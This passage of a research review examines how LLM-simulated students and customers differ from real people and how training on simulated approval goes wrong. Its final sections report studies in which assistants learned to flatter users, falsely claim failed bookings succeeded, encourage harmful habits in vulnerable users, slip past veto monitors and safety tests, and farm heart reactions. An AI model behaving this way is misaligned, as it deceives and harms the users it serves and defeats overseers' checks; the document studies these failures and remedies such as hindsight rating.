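A simulated student's state can be as simple as a list of past attempts. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 work through exercises in 30 tutoring programs, adding each graded attempt to the prompt. The models' average error rates fell much like those of 192 human learners. But Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that the models were learning mathematics. They suspect that these examples mostly showed the models where to enter answers and in what order, so a model could match the human improvement by getting used to the software.

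An average curve can also hide how individuals learn. If each student masters a rule suddenly, but at different times, the class's error rate still falls smoothly. Knowledge tracing models the learning of each small rule as such a jump. Yuan and colleagues are right to object when a simulated novice becomes an expert after one hint, but the suddenness is less of a problem than the student learning so much at once, regardless of what the hint covered.

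A reward depends on these curves because they determine how beneficial more practice seems. A tutor trained with a flat curve learns to skip practice because it adds no reward, and one trained with a curve that falls too fast learns to stop after one success.

### Forgetting

The day after a lesson, a real student may remember half the method it taught, whereas a simulated student has either the whole transcript or nothing.

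Studies of language models outside tutoring have found little that resembles human forgetting. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) tested how six models learn associations from repeated examples in their context. Accuracy later declined in only two of them, starting after 40 repetitions in one and 3,000 in the other, whereas more repetition usually strengthens memory in people. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that keeps its memories as text. The agent recalled between 59% and 89% of the material from one to ten nights earlier, with no downward trend.

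Developers can instead write forgetting into the simulator. Agent4Edu, a system that *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes, gives its simulated learners a version of the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured in the nineteenth century. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) uses a similar equation to help a tutor track what a student still remembers:

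r(t) = s × e^(−t/S)

Here r is the share retained after time t, s is the share at the start, and a larger S means slower forgetting.

The equation only helps a reward if S depends on how the student learned. In the hint example, suppose real students also solve a similar problem 80% of the time right after the worked answer and 60% after the hint, but 30% and 45% of the time the next day. S is then about 1 day for the worked answer and 3.5 days for the hint. A simulator that used 2 days for both would predict 49% and 36% for the next day, and would still rank the worked answer higher. Any shared S multiplies both figures by the same amount, so it never changes which reply ranks higher. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* varies S by concept, which doesn't help in choosing between two replies about the same concept.

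### Whether the same problems are hard

The models in Li and colleagues' study were poor at judging which exam questions students find hard, and their own answers predicted difficulty no better. The researchers treated the models as a class of students taking the exams and estimated each question's difficulty from their answers. They used the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The rank correlation between these estimates and the questions' difficulty for real test-takers ranged from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics.

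Many questions that are hard for people were easy for the models. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were solved by at least 90% of the models. For SAT mathematics, the share was 32%. Telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, and sometimes raised it.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes other cases of the same bias. In one, ten models underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam. The paper also reports that simulated test-takers differ too little from one another.

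*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) is more encouraging. It simulated classes of students with different abilities to predict which math questions real students find hard. Given an easy question and a hard one, the simulated classes ranked them correctly 77% to 90% of the time, though this is a much coarser task than predicting which explanation will help. Models that were weaker at math often simulated struggling students better, which supports PedagogicalRL's choice of a small model. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) simulates weaker students another way, by blending a strong model's output probabilities with those of a weak model trained to make errors.

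Training suffers if the simulated student and real students find different problems hard. If the simulated student solves a problem after every conversation, the solve rate is always the same and gives GRPO no training signal, even if real students badly need help with that problem. PedagogicalRL makes this less common by choosing problems that Llama usually fails, but these may not be the ones real students find hard.

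### Data for a more realistic simulator

Conversations like Eedi's can teach a simulator how students write and, with many more examples, perhaps which mistakes they make. *SMART* (2025) shows how to use exam data as well. It trains a model on students' scored answers and estimates of their ability, then uses DPO to favor answers that a student of that ability would likely give. This could correct how difficult simulated students find problems, but neither kind of data shows how a student changes. The Eedi data are anonymous, and Scarlatos and colleagues had no earlier conversations by the same students.

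To fit learning curves, developers need each student's answers in order over many problems. To fit forgetting, they also need dates and later tests taken without the tutor. Such records exist for flashcards, and *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (2026) cites a public collection of review logs from the program Anki. It also notes that nobody in the field has run randomized comparisons of the leading scheduling methods. A flashcard log can show how fast someone forgets a word, but not whether they would have remembered it longer after a hint than after an explanation.

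Tutoring logs can't show whether a kind of help benefits students later, because tutors choose their help to suit the student. If they give worked answers mainly to students who are struggling, worked answers will look harmful. A developer therefore needs to assign the help at random and test students later. Yuan and colleagues add that learner data are expensive to collect, often lack the teaching materials, and are hard to share for privacy reasons.

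In the hint example, the developer would need about 80 students per reply for the next-day difference between 30% and 45% to be twice its standard error. Testing every message a tutor might send would therefore take far too many students, but testing a few broad kinds of help is feasible, and the results could set a separate S for each kind.

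## τ-bench with 451 people: how simulated users differ in effort, ambiguity and complaint

A simulated customer, like a simulated student, can mislead training by reacting differently from a real person. The differences that matter most for an assistant are in how much effort people make, how clearly they explain what they want, and whether they complain or leave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these differences by having 451 people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents.

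### The same tasks with people and with simulators

τ-bench is a test with 165 tasks set in an online shop and an airline. The agent is a language model that can look up and change records in a database and must follow company policy. Another language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. Each attempt is automatically scored 1 or 0, depending mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

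Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions to paid participants in the United States, who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customers with the same agent. Twenty-seven were prompted simulators, and four were models further trained to imitate people.

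The User-Sim Index summarizes how closely a simulator matches the participants on a scale from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six parts:

- Style: how long, varied and polite the customer's messages are.
- Information: how much the customer says at the start, and how many details, such as order numbers, each message contains.
- Clarification: how often the customer hedges, sounds certain, asks questions or objects.
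- Reaction to errors: how often the customer uses emotional or accusing words or changes plan.
- Outcomes: whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people on tasks of similar difficulty.
- Ratings: how close the simulator's survey answers are to the participants'.

The first four parts average the results of a formula that compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

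For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a match of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a match of 7. For the last two parts, the researchers subtract the average gap in success rates or survey answers from 100.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
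|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

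The top row compares the groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is a practical ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, at 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved quite unlike the participants, but when it played the customer, the agent's success rates matched those with human customers as well as one group of participants matched another. A realistic success rate is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person.

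UserLM-8B and HumanLM-opinion are specialized simulators, and HumanLM-opinion came last of all 31. Small specialized models had trouble keeping to the detailed roles, and UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

The formula heavily penalizes small differences in rare behavior. In a comparison on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5 mini never did, which gives a match of 0. GPT-5 mini was polite in 44% of messages and people in 11%, a much larger gap, but the match is 40. The raw percentages are therefore often more informative than the index. Zhou and colleagues trained no agents, so they did not test whether training with a higher-index simulator produces a better assistant.

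### Information, uncertainty and complaint

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number, a participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked the participant to identify the order, they wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the first request in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the participant needed eight.

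Simulators also tend to give their information early. On the 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a similar habit in everyday planning. Their 146 participants usually worked out a trip or a recipe step by step, whereas simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. (Choosing gifts was the exception.)

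This error can make questions look less useful than they are, because a customer who has already explained everything leaves little to ask about. CollabLLM's simulator starts out vague and then answers whatever it is asked, so it probably makes questions look more useful than they are.

GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, but much of this uncertainty had no bearing on the task. In a task about exchanging luggage, it wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck while offering the agent another email address to try. The participant with the air purifier hedged less but couldn't identify the order, which left the agent with a problem to solve.

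In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The participant answered "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologized and asked for help finding the right booking. It also told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip. When a simulated customer adapts like this without complaint, a reward based on the customer's reaction would hardly register the agent's mistake. GPT-4o changed its plan or request in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, but these figures cover all messages, not only those that follow an error.

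People also rarely used openly emotional words, which appeared in 1.3% of their messages on the 50 tasks, the same rate as for GPT-5 mini. Participants seem to have shown annoyance more through short, blunt replies, and lists of emotional words don't detect these.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini a more realistic simulated user with a prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and push back after errors. Politeness fell from 44% to 28% of messages, still well above the 11% for people. Uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional words became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

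### Why the agent succeeds more often

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when the users were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers supply what the agent needs and put up with its errors. The agent did worse with the four specialized simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' failure to follow instructions.

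Some of the gap may come from the participants' difficulty with their roles. In a separate study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, and examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The customer was at fault in 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators, while the agent was at fault in 24% and 49%. People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. A participant who forgets the second item on somebody else's shopping list might well remember it on their own, so success with real customers could be higher than 63.6%.

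The size and even the direction of the error depended on the task. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at six levels of difficulty, so that the agent's average success with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. But on tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. (They set the levels from just five runs per task, so some of the extreme results would have moved toward the average anyway.)

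The agent's success rate also varied with the customer's dialect. It was 50.6% for participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English, so a developer can't correct simulated success rates by subtracting one fixed number.

### Inflated ratings and a weak task score

Simulators also rated the agent too favorably. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations as the participants, so a smoother chat can't explain the difference. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher on a three-step scale for how human it seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-step scale for willingness to use it again. Its overall score was about 0.7 points higher. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

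As in the hint example, a uniform excess would do no harm in training, but the averages don't show whether this one was uniform.

The automatic task score doesn't reward flattery, but it reflects little of what people valued. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 and in about 67% of those that scored 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were also nearly the same in both groups. One reason is that the score accepts only one final state of the database, although a customer may be happy with another solution. Correctly refusing a request that policy forbids also scores 1, though few customers would call that a success.

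The participants' verdicts are also limited because the participants couldn't see the database. An agent that wrongly reported a completed refund could still have satisfied them. A reward for delayed benefit would need to measure both whether the refund arrived and how much trouble it took to get it.

### Tutoring, writing and a wider range of users

Simulators can still be useful for ranking assistants. In Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), *SimulatorArena*, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either getting help with a math problem or writing a document. GPT-4o then played the users and rated the simulated conversations. The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, and compared GPT-4o's average rating for each group with people's. With a basic prompt that had the simulator reason before replying, the rank correlation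 was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. When the prompt also described an individual user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

The descriptions made the simulated users' messages more realistic. For tutoring, the best description covered how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they sought clarification. With it, simulated math students wrote 24 words per message, compared with 90 with the basic prompt and 16 for people.

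This result is more encouraging than the failed prompt in τ-bench, perhaps because Dou and colleagues described each person separately instead of giving every simulated user the same instructions. But they extracted each description from the real conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. Training also requires ranking two replies by the same assistant, which is harder than ranking nine assistants when some are much weaker than others.

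When two participants had the same assistant and the same math problem, their ratings differed 85% of the time, and by more than one point out of ten 56% of the time. The human ceiling of 97.4 for ratings in τ-bench therefore seems too high for individual conversations. It may reflect group averages, which agree more closely.

A simulator can also match people on average while missing most of their variety. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of a chatbot, using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described each user's behavior, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the clusters, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding, the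 best simulators differed from real users by about 0.25, compared with 0.03 between two sets of real users, and on writing by about 0.41, compared with 0.02.

On coding, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce users who were terse or simply gave orders, and it invented friendly ones who said hello, goodbye and thank you. Its faults were much the same in τ-bench, although the coding users were pursuing their own aims. Drawing each simulated user at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the difference on coding slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226.

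The specialized simulators did much better on coding and writing than in τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion was about as close to real users as the best general models on coding, and UserLM-8B was the closest of all on writing, although it had trained on conversations from the same source. These models probably did worse in τ-bench because they write like users but can't reliably carry out a detailed assignment. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found this trade-off between sounding natural and staying on task in newer models too. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to its task but passed for a real user in only 10.2% of conversations, while UserLM-8B could end a chat before stating all its requirements. The paper's own simulator, UserLM-2.0, was trained for both qualities. Its conversations met both standards for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1%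 for the best earlier simulator.

### Customers who can really leave

The participants in τ-bench were paid to play assigned roles, mostly spoke English as their first language, and talked to a single agent. They had no real refund at stake and little reason to give up. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard careless conversations, based partly on whether the participant had made a reasonable effort. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including six that a researcher found acceptable. This filter may have removed some of the least patient participants, so the real gap in effort could be larger than the measured one.

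*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service instead of role-play. Of these chats, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with the real one. Simulated versions of customers who eventually bought were about as interested as the real ones. Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers more often weighed up the offer instead, in 40.1% of messages compared with 21.9% for the real customers.

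Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient corrected most of the average error, but it made the eventual buyers too reluctant and left the difference between the two groups almost unchanged. The simulator could act like a customer losing interest but couldn't identify which customers were losing interest. Chen's comparison also covers only points where the real customer wrote something, so it excludes the moment when a customer stops replying.

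### What another question costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent satisfies 70% of customers if it acts at once, and 80% of those who stay if it asks another question first. Simulated customers always stay, so asking seems to raise satisfaction by 10 percentage points. But if 15% of real customers leave when asked, the agent satisfies only 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of all real customers, which is worse than acting at once. A simulator can therefore rank the two replies wrongly even if it correctly predicts the satisfaction of customers who stay.

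A length penalty like CollabLLM's captures only part of the user's effort. Eight curt messages may contain fewer words than three polished ones and still be more annoying to write. An effort penalty designed for customer service also may not suit tutoring, because none of the τ-bench tasks involves learning, and a student's effort may be what produces the later benefit.

Some developers penalize an agent for asking questions that take effort to answer. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), the agent earns 0.05 for a helpful exchange and loses 0.1 for a question that takes moderate effort and 0.5 for one that takes a lot. Without this reward and these penalties, it asked 4.65 questions on average, and only about half were good. The penalties reduced the number of questions and raised the share of good ones. The developers chose the values by experiment, so they don't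 measure how much effort a question takes real users.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) comes closer to that with an LLM judge that gives higher effort scores to questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. Given two conversations with the same number of questions, people agreed with the judge 75% of the time about which took more effort. Limiting customer-service agents to between one and three questions lowered the effort score by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward, which means many of the questions had contributed little.

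Other researchers make the simulated customer less cooperative. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds four kinds of difficult behavior to τ-bench, including incomplete requests. In *ECom-Bench* (2025), giving simulated shoppers low patience reduced an agent's success rate on 20 tasks from 58.3% to 48.1%, while making them angry reduced it only to 55.0%. The developers assigned the shoppers' patience, so the drop doesn't show how often real shoppers give up.

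M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, built abandonment into training itself. Their assistant asks about details missing from a request for a picture, and its reward is the share of those details it recovers. An impatient simulated user answers a random number of questions p and then stops. If B details are missing, the chance that the user stops by question b is

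Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

When ten details are missing, 35% of users stop by the fifth question. Training with these users brought no clear advantage. In tests with impatient simulated users, the assistant trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, and one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

One possible reason is that the program fixed the user's limit before the conversation began and used the same limit for all the rollouts it compared. The assistant could learn to ask important questions early, but it couldn't learn to avoid annoying ones, because no question could make the user leave sooner.

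M R and colleagues then gave 76 people the original assistant and the one trained with patient users, and let them stop whenever they liked. People answered 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the original. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got pictures closer to the one they were trying to match. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the number of questions alone overstates the reduction in effort. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a user's patience depends on what the assistant has already asked, and a simulator with a fixed limit can't reproduce that.

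## Training on a simulated user's approval: manipulation, and verdicts delayed until after the outcome

In τ-bench, a simulated customer rated the agent more generously than people did. If such ratings are used as the reward, an assistant can learn to raise them without helping the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants to win a simulated user's approval, and the assistants learned to flatter users, mislead them and encourage harmful plans. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues try to prevent this by having the simulated user rate advice only after seeing how it turned out.

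### How the assistant earned approval

Williams and colleagues built four settings:

- Therapy talk: a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or overspending.
- Booking assistance: the assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- Action advice: a user asks whether to try something risky for the first time, does or doesn't do it, and then continues the conversation.
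- Political questions: a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own views.

The assistant gave only one or two replies per conversation. After each reply, a language model rated it from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. This model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in action advice, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if the model gave 6 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the reward was 7.

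In each round of training, the assistant held 160 conversations. The ten with the highest rewards counted as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. The researchers then trained the assistant on both groups with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples, without needing two replies to the same message. They chose it because companies usually get isolated thumbs up and down from their users. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

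The assistant was also a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had already had safety training and at first behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy conversations, the assistant stopped mentioning the consequences of a bad habit and began encouraging the habit. In booking assistance, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. When giving advice, it left out the risks, so more simulated users went ahead. It also agreed with political views, even extreme ones. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in much the same way.

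### Singling out 2% of users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. That is implausible for people seeking therapy, many of whom would value an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population. Each conversation began with notes implying either that the user was vulnerable and easily persuaded by the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. The two groups also rated replies differently. In conversations about overspending, for example, the researchers instructed the rating model that vulnerable users wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, while the others wanted it to tell them to stop.

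Making vulnerable users rarer hardly reduced the harm to them. Even when they were only 2% of users, the trained assistant encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The selection of training examples helps explain this. Two percent of 160 conversations is about three, and if harmful replies to those three users get top ratings, they make up almost a third of the ten thumbs-up examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that this method lets even a rare strategy into the training data if it scores well. GRPO, by contrast, compares only replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only what the assistant already says fairly often to that user.

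The assistant learned to target vulnerable users even when nothing described them as gullible. In further experiments with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to exploit the red group even faster than users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. In another version, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the assistant could only tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. Removing user profiles would therefore not reliably prevent this targeting.

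### Why ordinary tests and vetoes missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained assistants two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for assistants trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behavior. For the assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users, they didn't change at all. The test questions contained no sign of a vulnerable user, so they didn't trigger the behavior.

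Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the test results more misleading. The assistant's test scores improved, but the examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Having the therapy assistant write private notes before replying was no safeguard either, because it usually used them to explain that the harmful advice was for the user's own good.

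The researchers also tried a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before training. They gave it a general instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they used the vetoed conversations in training as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model let many of these conversations through, even though it had information about the hidden errors and its instructions gave concealing them as an example of deception.

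In therapy talk and political questions, the veto failed for a different reason. It removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant became harmful anyway. Among the remaining conversations, slightly more indulgent replies presumably still got higher ratings, and the assistant carried the pattern further than any example it had trained on. The veto checked each conversation separately, so it couldn't remove a trend across acceptable ones.

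Researchers have since tried to reward honesty more directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions rewards that specifically target deception and signals from a model that monitors itself. It also covers distorted and coercive persuasion, and compares remedies by how much they reduce persuasiveness.

### Larger models are not always safer

Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of the four settings (all but booking) with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half the users in each setting vulnerable and trained the models with GRPO. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how harmful each reply was, and the researchers measured how much worse the assistant treated vulnerable users than the others.

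In therapy talk, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). They exploited them more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the assistant that it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation, but larger models became safer than smaller ones only when the vulnerable users also stopped writing in a way that asked for approval. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they also seem better at detecting and using an unspoken wish for validation.

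Safety training still mattered, since two mid-sized models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But the assistants' replies before training on approval hardly predicted which assistants would become harmful, and most safety tests were no better. A sycophancy test did predict harmful behavior in action advice, where the assistant had to guess what the user wanted to hear.

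### A faulty simulator or a human weakness

These results may mean that the simulated user has a flaw that people lack, in which case the assistant has learned a trick that works only on a language model. Or the simulated user may correctly reproduce a weakness that people have.

In therapy talk, the researchers wrote the wish for approval into the rating instructions, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward such advice. It shows that a model can learn through training to identify such people if a few exist and something sets them apart. Williams and colleagues consider it plausible that at least a small minority would reward it. Booking assistance needs a weaker assumption, since almost anyone who can't see the error would be pleased to hear that the booking went through.

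A researcher could tell the two readings apart by showing people unlabelled replies from the original and the trained assistant and having them rate the replies on the spot. If people dislike the trained replies, the simulator is at fault and a more realistic one should help. If people like them too, a more realistic simulator would reproduce the problem, and researchers would then need to measure later whether the replies left people worse off. For therapy conversations, the raters would have to include vulnerable people, which is ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users.

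Checking against a second simulator is cheaper but weaker, since language models can share biases. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their reward model's ratings with another language model's and found low agreement, which they attributed to satisfaction being subjective. Some of what their assistants learned may therefore have been specific to one rater.

Approval from real users can be gamed as well as approval from simulated ones, at least in harmless-looking ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and added its prediction to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on this prediction raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The assistant's tone became more bubbly,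 and too much optimization produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so a farewell can earn one without improving the answer. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The live test didn't measure whether anyone was worse off afterwards.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) delays the simulated user's verdict until after the outcome. A simulated customer has a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers the cheapest one that meets it. The customer chats with the assistants of two shops, each offering three products, and decides what to buy, if anything. In ordinary training, the customer then says which shop gave better service, but in RLHS the customer finds out how the purchase turned out before judging. DPO or PPO is then used to train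 the shop assistant on these preferences.

With partial hindsight, the customer finds out only about the product they bought, as most real customers would. With oracle hindsight, the customer learns everything about all the products, including the ones they didn't buy.

The theoretical argument concerns whose expectations determine the rating. Let U be the customer's utility, meaning how well things really turn out for them. The two kinds of rating approximate

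immediate value = E[ U | what the customer believes after the chat ]

delayed value = E[ U | what the outcome model predicts for the customer's choice ]

The assistant can raise the immediate value by making the customer too optimistic. This doesn't raise the delayed value if the chat isn't part of the outcome model's input, because false claims about the product then can't affect the model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

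Liang and colleagues also calculate how long the rater has to wait. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error from stopping early is at most 9 for an immediate rating, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. This limit assumes that whatever the rater sees before rating is true.

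### Results in the simulated shop

Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and supplied the outcomes, and smaller Llama models played the shop assistants. The researchers measured the customers' actual utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable product costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

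The table gives results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Average rating | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet they gave the service almost perfect ratings. With partial hindsight, the average utility was 0.18, which is better than buying nothing but far from the maximum of 1. Partial hindsight worked nearly as well with the smaller, less accurate outcome model, which supports the argument that the method can work despite moderate errors in the outcomes. Results were similar for training with DPO and for advice on restaurants and online courses.

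In one conversation, the customer wanted 8K resolution, which two of the three televisions had. The third and cheapest, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed it was 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the cheaper of the two 8K televisions.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, measured this habit more closely. The team took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The figures show how often a Llama-3-8B assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

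| What the assistant knew | Before training (%) | After training on immediate satisfaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Feature unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

If the three cases are equally common, the assistant's information supported 73% of these claims before training and 39% afterwards. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it was not much more confused about the facts after training but had mostly stopped reporting them faithfully. The follow-up used assistants from the earlier experiments, so it explains the original result more than it replicates it.

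### Two hundred people in the shop

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of assistant with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants got advice from a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half from one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

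| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (%) | 64 | 23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants equally well. Afterwards, the ratings differed by 1.06 points, more than five times the standard error. So the second reading is right for shopping advice. Real people gave good ratings to misleading advice, and a perfectly realistic simulated customer would have done the same.

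In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shop conversations. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten pairs, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement on all ten pairs is encouraging, but a simulator that is right only 80% or 90% of the time would also be fairly likely to achieve it.

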